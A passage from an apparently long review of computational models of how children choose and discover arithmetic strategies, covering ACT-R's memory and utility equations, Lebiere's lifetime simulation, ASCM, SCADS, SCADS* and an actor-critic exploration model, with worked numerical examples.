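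Like the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study, the program never adopts a wrong strategy. This match is little evidence for the model, because the program cannot create strategies at all. Crowley, Shrager and Siegler (1997) later concluded in *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms* that associations alone could not fully explain both the variety in children's strategies and the limits on it. By then Siegler had developed the 1988 scheme into ASCM, a model of strategy choice. He and Shrager later added a part that proposes new strategies and another that rejects the faulty ones.

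## 1992 to 2011: ACT-R, where practice and payoff set the mix of strategies

Siegler and Shrager designed their program's memory for arithmetic and fitted it only to arithmetic data. ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is a general theory of memory and skill, written as a program, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have developed since the early 1990s. It uses the same equations for tasks as different as adding digits, recognising sentences and identifying aircraft on a radar screen. A modeller supplies the facts and rules for the task, and the equations determine which facts the program can recall, how long recall takes, and which of several procedures it uses.

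### Facts, rules and the odds of needing them

ACT-R stores each fact as a "chunk", a small record with labelled slots. The chunk for 3 + 4 = 7 has a slot for each number, one for the operation and one for the result. Its procedures are production rules. Anderson, Reder and Lebiere (1996), in *Working Memory*, give an example from column addition, which might apply when a child adding 531 and 248 reaches the tens column. In plain words:

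- IF the goal is to write an answer in this column, the column contains two digits, and a third number is their sum,
- THEN write the third number in the column.

The page shows the 3 and the 4 but not their sum, so ACT-R has to recall that 3 + 4 = 7 before the rule can act. How quickly the rule can act therefore depends on the state of that memory. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a version of ACT-R that runs one rule at a time, at about 50 milliseconds each, and recalls one chunk at a time.

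The "rational" in ACT-R's name comes from an argument about what memory is for. People can't have every fact equally ready, so a well-adapted memory would make the facts they are most likely to need next the easiest to retrieve. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler measured how well past occurrences of an item, such as a word in newspaper headlines, predict its next one. An item was more likely to recur if it had appeared often and recently, and its odds of recurring fell quickly at first and then more slowly as time passed. Anderson and his colleagues built the same curve into ACT-R's memory. Anderson (1996) describes the processes that select knowledge as tuned to the statistical structure of the environment. The main memory equation therefore has a justification that doesn't depend on children's arithmetic, unlike Siegler and Shrager's criterion and sampling rule.

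### What practice does to a memory

Activation is a number that sets how likely ACT-R is to recall a chunk and how fast. Its main part is the base level, which reflects past use:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Each t is the time since one of the n occasions on which the person encountered or used the fact, and d sets how fast each occasion's effect fades. Modellers usually set d to 0.5, so an occasion counts half as much once it is four times as old.

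The current situation then raises or lowers the total:

A = B + Σ WⱼSⱼ − Σ D mₖ + noise

In the first sum, each W is the attention given to one cue, such as the 3 in 3 + 4, and each S is the strength of the link from that cue to the chunk. A cue linked to many facts has a weaker link to each of them. The second sum, called partial matching, lets ACT-R recall a chunk that differs from what the rule specifies, but with a penalty. Here m measures how different the two are on one slot, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and D sets the size of the penalty.

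ACT-R recalls a chunk only if its activation is above a threshold, τ. Because activation is noisy, this gives a probability, where A now leaves out the noise and s sets its size:

P(recall) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

The time that recall takes falls as activation rises, with F as a scaling factor:

T = F e^(−A)

An illustration with the base level alone shows how a mix of strategies follows from these equations. Suppose that d is 0.5, τ is 0 and s is 0.5, and that a child's encounters with a fact are spread evenly over her age. The sum inside the logarithm is then close to 2n/√age, and the odds of recall are the square of that number. If she counts whenever recall fails, her strategies are as follows:

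| Age (time units) | Times she has met the fact | Base level | Recalls | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | ln 4 = 1.39 | 94% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 20 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 | 14% | 86% |
| 40,000 | 800 | ln 8 = 2.08 | 98% | 2% |
| 40,000 | 80 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 | 39% | 61% |

The child practises at a constant rate and has always encountered the common fact ten times as often as the rare one. Recall of the common fact is nearly complete by the first age, but recall of the rare one is still growing at the second. Children encounter small sums more often than large ones, so they should move to retrieval on small sums first, and they do.

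The equation also allows for forgetting, which Siegler and Shrager's program had no rule for. If the child at age 10,000 goes another 10,000 units without meeting either fact, her recall drops to 73% for the common one and 3% for the rare one. After a long enough summer holiday, she should go back to counting for sums she had begun to recall.

Partial matching explains some of the errors. When several chunks compete, or several production rules, the chance that ACT-R selects one of them is

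P(i) = e^(Vᵢ/t) / Σ e^(Vⱼ/t)

where V is the activation of a chunk or the value of a rule, and t sets the amount of noise. Suppose that a child tries to recall 3 + 4, that the only competitor is 3 + 3 = 6, and that the mismatch between 4 and 3 costs that chunk 1 unit. With t at 0.5 and equal base levels, she recalls the right chunk 88% of the time. If she has practised 3 + 3 more, so that its base level is 0.5 higher, the figure drops to 73% and she answers "6" on the other 27%. Mistakes therefore come mostly from similar problems, and more often from well-practised ones.

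Much of the evidence for these equations comes from outside arithmetic. In an experiment by Pirolli and Anderson, people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Some of the characters and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. In the equations, a character or place that appears in three sentences instead of one is a weaker cue, which makes recall about 44% slower, and practice raises the base level of every sentence. Anderson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed times. They estimated two numbers from the data, but these only shift and stretch the predicted curve, so they cannot affect the correlation.

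Partial matching also has support from other tasks. Anderson, Reder and Lebiere asked people to remember a string of digits while solving an equation. People did worse on both tasks when either became harder, and most of their errors came from recalling the wrong item. The researchers attributed the loss to a fixed total for the attention weights, W, which the two tasks have to share. If so, a child with something else to remember should recall fewer sums and work out more by counting, even though she knows the same facts.

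### What payoff does to a procedure

Recall that fails leaves the program with a choice of other procedures. ACT-R learns a utility for each production rule, which early versions define as

U = PG − C

P is the estimated chance that using the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, usually in seconds. The selection equation above then converts the rules' utilities into how often each rule is used.

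In an invented example, a child values a right answer at 10. On some sums, the min strategy succeeds 85% of the time and takes 4 seconds, for a utility of 4.5. Shortcut-sum succeeds 95% of the time and takes 5.5 seconds, for a utility of 4. With t at 0.5, she uses min on 73% of trials. If she gets half a second faster at min, that rises to 88%. If her speed stays the same but a right answer becomes worth 20, the more accurate strategy gains more, and she uses shortcut-sum on 73% of trials. A teacher could therefore change the child's mix of strategies by making mistakes matter more, without teaching her anything.

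*A Rational Theory of Cognitive Strategy Selection and Change* (Wu and Anderson, 1992) applied this idea to people writing programs in Pascal. The language has two ways to repeat instructions until some condition is met. A "while" loop tests the condition before each pass, so it may never run the instructions, and a "repeat" loop tests it afterwards, so it runs them at least once. Either loop can do any job, but the less suitable one leads to clumsy code. About 80% of the programmers varied their choice to suit the problem, and 20% used the same loop throughout. Programmers took longer when the experimenters forced them to use the less suitable loop.

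Wu and Anderson print their simulation's rules, which show how much of this behaviour they built in. For the programmers who chose well from the start, they wrote one rule that picks "while" if the loop might run zero times and another that picks "repeat" if it must run at least once, so the rules' conditions already match the loop to the problem. For less adaptive programmers, they removed those conditions, let the program choose either loop, and added rules that check the unfinished code for redundant statements and switch loops if they find any. This resembles what one programmer did. She began with a "repeat" loop, paused, saw that an extra test was redundant, and rewrote her solution with "while". But Wu and Anderson wrote a different set of rules for each kind of programmer after seeing the results, so the paper is better evidence that people weigh costs than that ACT-R can derive their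 choices.

ACT-R has since changed the way it learns utilities. From version 6, it adjusts a rule's utility after each outcome:

new U = old U + α(R − old U)

R is the reward minus the time between the rule's action and the reward, and α is a learning rate, often 0.2. The older method averages over a rule's whole history, so its estimate changes slowly after long practice, while the new one always gives the latest outcome the same weight.

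The difference would matter for the challenge problems in Siegler and Jenkins's study, after which some children suddenly used min far more. Suppose that shortcut-sum has a utility of 4 and that a right answer is worth 10. Even a right answer to 2 + 23 gives R = −15 if the count takes 25 seconds, and one such trial lowers the utility to 0.2. Under the old method, the same trial would raise a child's estimate of how long the strategy takes by only 0.4 seconds if she had fifty earlier trials of 6 seconds each. The newer equation makes a sudden change in the mix much easier to explain, although this example also uses invented values.

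### Two strategies that look equally good

Children's choices between counting strategies depend on many things at once, including the problem, the child's speed and her chance of error. Lovett and Anderson (1995), in *Making Heads or Tails out of Selecting Problem-Solving Strategies*, devised a task in which they could control how often each strategy worked and record every success and failure from the start. In this Building Sticks task, a person makes a stick of a given length by adding and subtracting other sticks. She can "undershoot", starting with a stick that is too short and adding to it, or "overshoot", starting with one that is too long and subtracting from it.

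The researchers designed the problems so that both strategies looked equally promising. A computer program then changed the lengths of the building sticks by one or two pixels to determine whether undershooting or overshooting would work. None of the 68 students noticed the changes. Each student solved 90 problems. For one group, the better strategy worked on 80% of problems and the other strategy worked on the other 20%. For another group, the split was 60% and 40%. Two other groups had similar success rates but also received some problems with no solution.

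In ACT-R, each strategy is a single rule, and the program estimates its chance of success from experience:

P = (prior successes + successes) / (prior trials + successes + failures)

The prior numbers set the expected success rate at 50% before any experience. With two prior trials, four successes and one failure raise the estimate to 5/7, or 71%. With ten prior trials, they raise it only to 9/15, or 60%. Lovett and Anderson adjusted only the number of prior trials to fit the students' choices and kept the noise fixed.

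On average, students in the first two groups came close to "probability matching", choosing the better strategy about as often as it worked, on roughly 80% and 60% of problems. People also do this when they guess which of two lights will come on. Always choosing the better strategy would have solved more problems at the first attempt. The averages, however, hid differences between students, as average solution times had in the early work on min. Most students favoured the better strategy more than matching predicts. Three students in the 80% group chose it on at least 43 of the last 45 problems, which a person who was matching would do with a probability of about 0.003.

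ACT-R can produce either pattern, since its preference for the better strategy depends on the difference in success and the amount of noise. When Lovett and Anderson grouped all the trials by the model's predicted probability, the predictions explained 99% of the variance. That figure is so high mainly because pooling averages out differences between students. For individual students over the last 45 problems, ACT-R explained 66%, only slightly more than the 60% explained by the matching law, a much simpler rule. The individual results matter more, because a model of strategy choice is supposed to explain a single person's repertoire. Lovett and Anderson suggested that people might differ in how much they learn from one failure and in how much they value experimenting.

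The experiment still supports one part of the account of children. The students kept using a strategy that usually failed, even with plenty of evidence against it, so a child who keeps using sum after discovering min has not necessarily misunderstood anything. But the students did not have to discover either strategy, because a tutorial had shown them one sample problem solved each way before they began.

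### A lifetime of arithmetic

Christian Lebiere combined memory and counting in the largest ACT-R model of arithmetic of this period. He reported it in a 1998 dissertation, which Davies summarises, and in a shorter article. Modellers had simulated first graders, older children and adults separately, making new assumptions about what each group knew and choosing new parameters each time. Lebiere built his model partly to correct this practice. His final simulation covers 20 years of learning with one set of parameters. It receives about 2,000 addition and 2,000 multiplication problems a year, and Davies reports that all 20 years took about an hour and a half to run.

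The program has two groups of rules for addition:

- *Recall.* One rule retrieves a stored fact and another states the answer. Two more deal with zero, so that 0 + 7 and 7 + 0 need no stored fact. Another recodes ties such as 4 + 4 as "4 plus double".
- *Counting.* A few rules repeatedly move a count and a running total one step forward. To solve 4 + 3, the program steps the total from 4 to 5, 6 and 7 while the count goes from 0 to 3.

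When the program finishes a problem, it stores the completed goal as a chunk, or strengthens the chunk if one already exists. A sum it has counted only a few times is in memory but below the threshold for recall, and after enough repetitions the program can recall it. As in Siegler and Shrager's model, the program first learns answers by counting and later recalls them instead.

Small sums gain strength fastest because they are more common. In an earlier simulation of 500,000 problems, at about 100 a day, Lebiere presented 0 + 0 four times as often as 9 + 9. With the settings in the table above, a fourfold difference in practice multiplies the odds of recall by sixteen. This helps explain why people recall the answers to small problems faster and more accurately. The length of a count cannot explain this difference when people answer from memory.

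The program can make an error in two ways. It may recall a neighbouring problem through partial matching, or it may correctly recall a stored answer that is wrong. For example, if it once miscounted 2 + 1 as 4, it has stored the chunk 2 + 1 = 4 and can recall it later. This second kind of error is the ACT-R version of Siegler's finding that mistakes made while working out an answer reappear in memory.

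According to Davies, Lebiere's earlier simulations closely reproduced young children's accuracy on sums of numbers up to 5. They also reproduced how solution times fall over the school years while the gap between small and large problems narrows. However, they predicted too much improvement on large problems, probably because Lebiere had left counting out of that simulation. Davies also notes that Lebiere gave no statistics for the accuracy data or for multiplication. Lebiere (1999) claims in *The dynamics of cognition* that the lifetime model accounts for the central results of research on mental arithmetic in a single simulation.

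The failures are informative because they come from the memory equations. On 1 + 8, the program tended to recall 1 + 7 = 8 because both contain an 8, but people show no such tendency. When it solved 4 + 3 by counting, it used the facts that 1 follows 0 and 5 follows 4, and needlessly strengthened links from the problem to these facts. Lebiere fixed the first problem by strengthening only the links from slots that were already filled when the goal began, and the second by moving each counting step into a separate subgoal. The program also often confuses sums such as 6 + 7 with 7 + 6, which gives the right answer anyway, so it should make fewer errors on them than on sums such as 2 + 9. People's errors do not follow this pattern.

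Lebiere also found that the parameter values that fit people best gave the best performance. For noise, Davies reports that 0.25 gave the best combination of speed and accuracy. Performance therefore gives modellers a second reason to choose the values that fit human data, which helps answer the suspicion that they simply tried values until one worked. However, Lebiere's mathematical analysis showed that the final outcome of learning depends fundamentally on some of the parameters. This is understandable because the program stores its own answers, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves.

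The lifetime model derives the gradual shift from counting to recall, with its errors and solution times, over many years instead of a few weeks. It does not derive the ways of counting. Lebiere's counting rules solve 4 + 3 by starting from 4, so the program can already skip counting up to 4, which the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study took weeks to learn to do.

### When memory rules a strategy out

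Utility learning assumes that the strategies are all available and that the problem is to choose among them. For many decisions, though, what a person can remember leaves her with little to choose. Marewski and Schooler (2011), in *Cognitive niches*, developed this point for judgements such as which of two cities is larger. A strategy's cognitive niche is the set of situations in which a person can apply it at all. Three strategies illustrate the idea:

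- *Recognition.* If she has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses that one.
- *Fluency.* If she has heard of both, she chooses the one whose name comes to mind noticeably faster.
- *Knowledge.* If she has heard of both and can recall facts about them, such as which has an airport, she compares those facts.

ACT-R's equations can predict these niches from how often people meet each name. The 200 and 20 encounters in the table can stand for encounters with two city names, if recalling the chunk for a name counts as recognising it and the two recalls are independent. At age 10,000, the person recognises exactly one city on 82% of occasions and both on 13%. At age 40,000, she recognises exactly one on 61% and both on 38%. The recognition strategy has lost a quarter of its niche, mostly to the other two strategies, although she has learned nothing about which strategy works best.

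Marewski (2010) had set out the hypothesis in his dissertation as one of "non-overlapping cognitive niches", and tested it with an ACT-R model, simulations and experiments. Later work extended it from names to facts. *An Ecological Model of Memory and Inferences* (Link, Marewski and Schooler, 2016) used ACT-R's memory to predict which facts people know about real objects. *The Cognitive Niches of Knowledge-Based Decision Strategies* uses how often objects and facts occur together on the internet to predict whether people will recall a fact and how long they will take.

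Retrieval in arithmetic clearly has a niche, since a child cannot use it on a problem whose chunk is below the retrieval threshold. The idea works less well for counting strategies, whose niches overlap almost completely because a child who knows both the sum and min strategies can apply either to nearly any small problem. Even for cities, a person who recognises both names and knows some facts about them may be able to use either fluency or knowledge. Memory then narrows the options, and something like a learned utility has to select among them. The theory also takes the decision strategies as given and derives only when people can use them.

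### Handwritten rules and adjustable numbers

Critics of ACT-R object that a modeller who writes the rules and adjusts the parameters could make it fit almost anything. Its developers partly agree. Anderson and colleagues call rules written in advance "degrees of freedom", meaning choices a modeller can use to fit the data, and add that a model's structure is also a kind of parameter, though researchers seldom count it as one.

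The defence is that modellers do not choose ACT-R's parameters afresh for each task. They usually leave decay at 0.5 and the length of a rule's cycle at 50 milliseconds. The recall threshold, τ, and the time scale, F, vary a great deal, but across many models they have tended to vary together, as F = 0.35e^τ. By that formula, recall at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds whatever the task. A value that fits one experiment therefore limits what a modeller can reasonably claim in the next, whereas a program written only for addition has no such limit.

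Still, the limits are loose in places. In the same article, the strength of the prior is 2 for a light-guessing task and 10 for a radar task, and memory noise is typically 0.4, while Lebiere's best value was 0.25. Whitehill wrote the tutorial *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) because the official definition of the theory was spread over so many articles and books that outsiders struggled to learn its main parts. This also makes it hard to check whether a given value is normal. At the 2010 International Conference on Cognitive Modeling, Wong, Cokely and Schooler presented an online database of ACT-R parameters to make modelling more open.

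The more serious half of the objection is that shared parameters don't limit the rules. Lebiere kept one set of parameter values for the whole lifetime, but when the program's predictions went wrong, he changed how it represented ties, how it counted, and how it strengthened links. Each change is defensible by itself, but the final fit tests the equations and the changes together. Davies records a retort that neural-network models consist of nothing but parameter adjustment. The retort is fair about the number of parameters, but a training procedure sets most of them in a neural network, whereas a person writes the rules in ACT-R.

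### Rules that the program builds itself

One response is to let the program write more of its rules. Taatgen and Anderson added a process called production compilation, which takes two rules that act one after the other and builds a single rule with the effect of both. For 2 + 5, the original rules might be:

1. IF the goal is to add two numbers, THEN try to recall their sum.
2. IF a sum has come to mind, THEN say it.

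After using them on 2 + 5, ACT-R builds a third:

3. IF the goal is to add 2 and 5, THEN say "7".

The new rule contains the fact, so it skips the memory search. An observer would still record the answer as retrieval, but its speed no longer depends on a chunk's activation.

In the 2004 version of ACT-R, the new rule's estimated chance of success starts at zero. Each time the program builds the same rule again, the estimate moves 5% of the remaining way towards the first parent rule's estimate. If the parent succeeds 90% of the time, the new rule's estimate reaches 46% after 14 repetitions and 83% after 50. The program then begins to try the new rule, which eventually replaces the old pair because it is usually as reliable but quicker. Compilation therefore delays the use of a new procedure, unlike Siegler's novelty points, which favour it at first.

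Anderson and colleagues used this process to reduce the number of task-specific rules they wrote. Sixteen people learned to identify aircraft on a simulated naval radar screen, and improved from about 12 identifications per session to about 30. The researchers gave the model a simplified version of the participants' written instructions, together with general rules for following any instructions of that form. At first the model recalled each instruction, searched the menu for the right command and pressed the key. Later it had compiled rules that pressed the key directly. In one part of the task, the time between two key presses fell from 1.74 seconds to 0.30, and the improvement in the model's times was close to people's. They estimated only two parameters from the data, the recall threshold and the time to understand a word.

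This partly answers the objection about handwritten rules, because the task-specific rules came from instructions and practice. But the instructions already specified what to do, whereas the children Siegler and Jenkins studied had no instructions for the min strategy.

Compilation can sometimes produce a rule that nobody supplied or taught. Taatgen and Anderson's model of how children learn the English past tense starts with built-in general strategies, such as recalling a verb's past form or copying the pattern of another verb. Compiling the steps of the copying strategy produces a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb, a pattern the model gets from the language it hears.

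Compilation can merge fewer of the rules used in counting. ACT-R cannot merge two rules if the first starts a movement and the second has to wait for it to finish, so a child who raises a finger and then checks it would keep those steps separate. Even when two rules can merge, the new rule has the same effect as the old pair, so compilation, like Soar's chunking, would only speed up the sum strategy. To reach the min strategy, the program would also need something like HPM's heuristics.

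## 1995 to 2014: models that learn to choose and to discover strategies

Siegler and his colleagues took two stages to build a program that could move from the sum strategy to the min strategy. In 1995, he and Shipley published ASCM, the Adaptive Strategy Choice Simulation, which learns when to use each of its strategies. In 1998, Shrager and Siegler added parts that revise the strategies and called the larger program SCADS, for Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation. In *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, Siegler (2006) explains that they included only the mechanisms needed to generate the experimental data, to highlight the ones that seemed essential.

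### ASCM: choosing by track record

Like Siegler's 1988 program, ASCM chooses each strategy in proportion to its strength, which depends on how fast and accurate the strategy has been, both across all problems and on the individual problem. ASCM adds a third set of records, of speed and accuracy on problems that share a feature.

To see what the feature records add, suppose ASCM is choosing between shortcut-sum and min for 9 + 2, where one number is much smaller than the other. For simplicity, each score in this invented example is the proportion of right answers divided by the average time in seconds, and a strategy's strength is the average of its scores.

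| Record | Shortcut-sum | Min |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 90% right in 9 s: 0.10 | 80% right in 5 s: 0.16 |
| Problems with one much smaller number | 80% right in 10 s: 0.08 | 90% right in 3 s: 0.30 |
| 9 + 2 itself | 77% right in 11 s: 0.07 | 95% right in 2.5 s: 0.38 |
| Strength | 0.083 | 0.28 |

ASCM picks min with probability 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.083), or 77%. Without practice on 9 + 2, it would have only the first two records and would pick min 72% of the time. Without the feature record, the figure would be 62%. Practice on 8 + 1 and 7 + 2 therefore helps ASCM choose well on a similar problem it has never tried.

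ASCM also keeps the 1988 version's novelty points, which give a new strategy its first trials. If shortcut-sum has a strength of 0.09 and a newly added min strategy gets 0.03 novelty points, ASCM tries min on a quarter of trials. With 0.27 novelty points, it would use min on three quarters of trials from the start. Children took up min slowly, so modellers have to keep the novelty points low to match them.

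With practice, ASCM's mix of strategies changes much as the 1988 program's did. Researchers had mostly tested claims about such changes against children's reports of how they solved problems. *Unraveling latent cognitive, metacognitive, strategic, and affective processes underlying children's problem-solving* (2025) fits a Bayesian model called BMAPS, which estimates a child's mixture of strategies without self-reports. One of its parameters represents the confidence criterion, and two others describe how long a child searches before switching strategies.

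### SCADS: revising the strategy just used

ASCM could not discover a strategy. SCADS keeps its memory and its way of choosing, and adds what Siegler calls a metacognitive system, which monitors and revises the program's own procedures. The design follows a proposal by Crowley and colleagues that metacognitive and associative processes compete for control. The new system has three parts:

- *The attentional spotlight.* SCADS has limited attention. It spends this attention on carrying out any strategy it has not mastered, which makes mistakes less likely. As the strategy becomes automatic, attention becomes free for the second part.
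- *Two strategy-change heuristics.* These work on the trace of the problem that SCADS has just solved. One deletes a sequence of steps that repeats another. The other applies when a strategy does better with its steps in a particular order, and creates a version that always uses that order.
- *The goal sketch filter.* Before SCADS tries a proposed strategy, the filter checks that the strategy represents both numbers and that the total includes both. SCADS discards any proposal that fails.

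In simplified form, these parts could lead from sum to min as follows:

1. On 2 + 5, SCADS counts "1, 2", then "1, 2, 3, 4, 5", then all seven fingers. At first this takes all its attention.
2. After practice, the first heuristic finds that the final count repeats the two earlier ones. Removing the repetition leaves a single count from 1 to 7, which is shortcut-sum.
3. Shortcut-sum works better on 5 + 2 than on 2 + 5, because SCADS has to keep track of the second number while it counts the total. The second heuristic creates a version that always starts with the larger number.
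4. The count from 1 to 5 only reaches a number that the problem has already stated. Removing it leaves "5, 6, 7", which is min.

The heuristics also propose faulty strategies. One counts the first number twice, which would give 4 for 2 + 5. The filter rejects it because nothing represents the 5. Another might raise fingers for both numbers but count only the fingers on the second hand. The filter rejects this too, because the total leaves out the first number. Min passes if the filter accepts the word "five" as representing five things.

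HPM also removed wasted steps, but it kept a trace of everything it had done. SCADS needs a trace of only the last problem, which is more plausible for a five-year-old. The attentional spotlight also offers a reason why children discover strategies on problems they can already solve. A child who is struggling has no attention left for revising her procedure.

### Eight matches with children

In *SCADS*, Shrager and Siegler claimed that the program behaves like children in at least eight ways. The table pairs each similarity with the part of the program that most plausibly produces it.

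| What children and SCADS both do | Likely source in SCADS |
|---|---|
| Use several strategies over long periods | Choice in proportion to strength |
| Choose strategies adaptively | Records of speed and accuracy |
| Discover the same strategies | Heuristics and filter |
| Discover them in the same sequence | Starting strategy and heuristics |
| Discover them without trial and error | Filter |
| Discover them without having failed | Attentional spotlight |
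| Generalise a new strategy narrowly | Stronger records of the old strategies |
| Generalise it more broadly after challenging problems | Poor results of the old strategies on those problems |

The last match is the most impressive, because the records that govern ordinary choices can also explain the jump. On 2 + 23, shortcut-sum takes 25 counts and min takes two, so a few such trials weaken shortcut-sum and strengthen min. The absence of trial and error is much weaker evidence, because the filter guarantees it.

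All eight matches are also qualitative. Hansen and colleagues point out that SCADS changes its strategies far more rapidly than the children did. They could not measure the difference exactly because, as Siegler told them, the detailed raw data were not available.

### SCADS* and problems like 18 + 5 − 5

A child can solve 18 + 5 − 5 by adding 5 and then subtracting it, or by noticing that the fives cancel. Siegler and Stern (1998) studied how children discover this shortcut. They gave German second graders 20 three-number problems a week for eight weeks. The 31 children who did not use the shortcut in the first session were assigned to two groups. In four of the later sessions, one group received only problems that the shortcut solves, while the other also received problems such as 18 + 5 − 7, where nothing cancels.

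The researchers recorded the children's solution times and asked how they had got each answer. Sometimes a child answered within four seconds, with no sign of calculating, but said that she had added and subtracted, which Siegler and Stern called the unconscious shortcut. Almost 90% of the children used it before they first reported the shortcut. Average times fell abruptly, from 12 seconds on the three trials before a child first used the unconscious shortcut to under 3 seconds on that trial. In the group that received only cancelling problems, the unconscious shortcut accounted for 80% of the three trials before a child's first reported shortcut, compared with 9% of trials in the whole experiment.

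These results show that children's behaviour often changed before their explanations did. They are weaker evidence that the children were unaware of the shortcut, since a child who noticed it might think she was supposed to calculate and so say that she had.

Siegler and Araya (2005) extended SCADS to model this discovery, and called the new version SCADS*. It starts out able to add and subtract, and it also has the rule that any number minus itself is zero. Its behaviour changes gradually:

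1. Its attention starts on the left, at 18, and it has no resources to spare. It calculates 18 + 5 = 23 and 23 − 5 = 18.
2. Practice frees some resources. When its attention reaches the last 5, it can interrupt the calculation and choose again. It now uses 5 − 5 = 0, and answers 18.
3. Each success at the right-hand end of the problem primes the shortcut, and this priming spreads leftward. The interruption comes earlier, while the program is still adding 18 and 5.
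4. Eventually it compares the last two numbers before it calculates anything.

SCADS* also has to learn when the shortcut applies. It encodes many features of each problem, including useless ones such as the colour of the type, and compares how often the shortcut does unusually well with and without each feature. Suppose the shortcut does unusually well on 90% of trials where the last two numbers match and on none where they differ, but on 45% of trials with red type and 45% with black. SCADS* then starts to use the match to decide when to apply the shortcut, and ignores the colour. The modeller therefore does not have to select the relevant features.

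The program can report a strategy only after its number of uses multiplied by its average time passes a threshold. If the threshold were 10, for example, the program could report a 12-second calculation after one use, but a 2.5-second shortcut only after five. This produces an unconscious period, during which the program uses a strategy it cannot yet report, but the rule seems to have little justification beyond that result. It also only partly fits the addition study, because some children could explain min, a quick strategy, the first time they used it.

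Siegler reports that SCADS* reproduced all nine main findings in 50 runs with varied settings. It discovered the shortcut on every run and the unconscious shortcut on 81%. But on 30% of runs it used the shortcut without first using the unconscious form, which the children did less often. In the last three problems before the first reported shortcut, the unconscious form made up 60% of trials, compared with 7% overall.

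SCADS* also reproduced a lapse in the children's learning. At the start of the session after their discovery, fewer than 35% of the children who received only cancelling problems used the shortcut on each of the first four trials, though more than 90% were using it again by the end. The program's memories of how well each strategy works blur between sessions, so the best strategies lose strength and the worst gain it. But it keeps part of what it has learned, so it relearns the shortcut more quickly each time.

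### A filter that needs explaining

SCADS and SCADS* both depend on a filter to reject faulty strategies, and Hansen and colleagues object that neither the theory nor the simulation explains how children acquire this filter. The filter requires an addition procedure to represent both numbers and include both in the total. This requirement is a large part of what a child has to understand about addition, yet SCADS includes it before the model has mastered addition.

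Some independent evidence suggests that children have such knowledge. Siegler and Crowley (1994) found that five-year-olds who had not yet discovered min still rated it as better than a faulty strategy when they saw both. So Shrager and Siegler had a reason to include the filter besides fixing their program. But a child who can judge a strategy an adult shows her may not check each of her own ideas before trying it. Even if she does, the model doesn't explain how she learned to judge strategies.

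Giles and colleagues go further and say there is no evidence of metacognition in children's discoveries, since children often have little insight into their own strategies. They also argue that models of this type cannot explain why practice or a change of problems would lead to new strategies, because nothing stops a program once it starts editing. This second argument is too strong against SCADS, in which practice frees the attention that editing needs, and the records of speed and accuracy change with the problems the program is given. But the argument does suggest one reason why SCADS changes too fast, which is that a few edits are enough to get from sum to min once attention is free.

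### Exploring near what children already know

Shrager and Siegler needed a filter because they assumed that children would otherwise explore at random. Hansen and colleagues dispute this assumption. In their biased exploration model, the program explores by drifting into things children have already learned to do, which rarely lead to a faulty strategy.

By the time children learn to add, they can recite the number words in order, put up a requested number of fingers (the "give-a-number" task), and count a set of objects to find out how many there are (the "how-many" task). The sum strategy consists of two give-a-number tasks followed by a how-many task.

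At each moment, the model's state consists of the number of fingers raised, from 0 to 5, and the last number it said. This makes 36 possible states for each problem. In each state it can take one of five actions:

- give the first number
- give the second number
- count how many fingers are up
- raise one more finger and say the next number
- state the last number said as the answer

The model covers the ten problems with sums up to 5, with a separate table of 36 states for each. Each state has five actions, so the model stores 1,800 action preferences. Hansen and colleagues set these preferences so the model would start with the sum strategy. They also added a weak preference for raising another finger and saying the next number, because counting onward is a familiar habit.

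On 2 + 3, the habit can turn sum into shortcut-sum after the first step:

| Step | Sum | Shortcut-sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give 2: two fingers up, "two" | Give 2: two fingers up, "two" |
| 2 | Give 3: five fingers up, "three" | Next number: three fingers up, "three" |
| 3 | How many: five fingers up, "five" | Next number: four fingers up, "four" |
| 4 | Answer five | Next number: five fingers up, "five" |
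| 5 | | Answer five |

The model learns by the actor-critic method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to reward. The "actor" chooses an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the stored preferences. The "critic" predicts how much reward will follow from each state. After each action, the program calculates the prediction error:

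error = reward now + reward predicted from the new state − reward predicted from the old state

A positive error strengthens the action and raises the critic's prediction for the old state. A negative error does the reverse.

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points and each count loses 1. With two fingers up, the sum strategy needs three more counts to give the second number and five to count the total, so the critic predicts 10 − 8 = 2. Habit then leads the model to raise a third finger and say "three". If earlier attempts have taught the critic to predict 8 from this new state, the error is −1 + 8 − 2 = 5, and the model becomes more likely to count on next time. As it does so more often, the prediction for the old state rises towards 7 and the error shrinks to zero.

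The min strategy develops because the model can also recall the result of a smaller task. After giving 3 many times, it can put up three fingers at once and say "three" without counting them. On 2 + 3, recalling 3 leaves two counts, for a reward of 8, while recalling 2 leaves three, for a reward of 7. Taking more time lowers the reward, which favours starting with the larger number.

### What the simulation found

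Hansen and colleagues ran the model 100 times. Each run began with two preliminary blocks to represent the children's earlier practice, followed by four blocks of 35 problems to match the study of children. The shares of the sum, shortcut-sum, min and retrieval strategies rose and fell gradually, and min appeared at about the same time as it did in the children.

The model gave wrong answers on 13.4% of trials, compared with 15% for the children. Most of the errors the researchers sorted came from recalling a wrong answer. The only other common error was counting past the total, which Siegler and Jenkins had occasionally seen in children. Hansen and colleagues predict that children make this error mainly early in learning, before they can use shortcut-sum reliably.

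They report that the model never added by counting one number twice, although its five actions allow this. For example, it could give 2 twice and then count four fingers. The model avoids doing so because its starting procedure already earns rewards, and actor-critic learning changes that procedure only a little at a time. But the researchers may have missed cases. Just over half of the errors fell into a small number of repeated sequences, and the researchers did not categorise all the others because it would have taken too long. A faulty procedure that the model tried once and abandoned would be among those rarer sequences.

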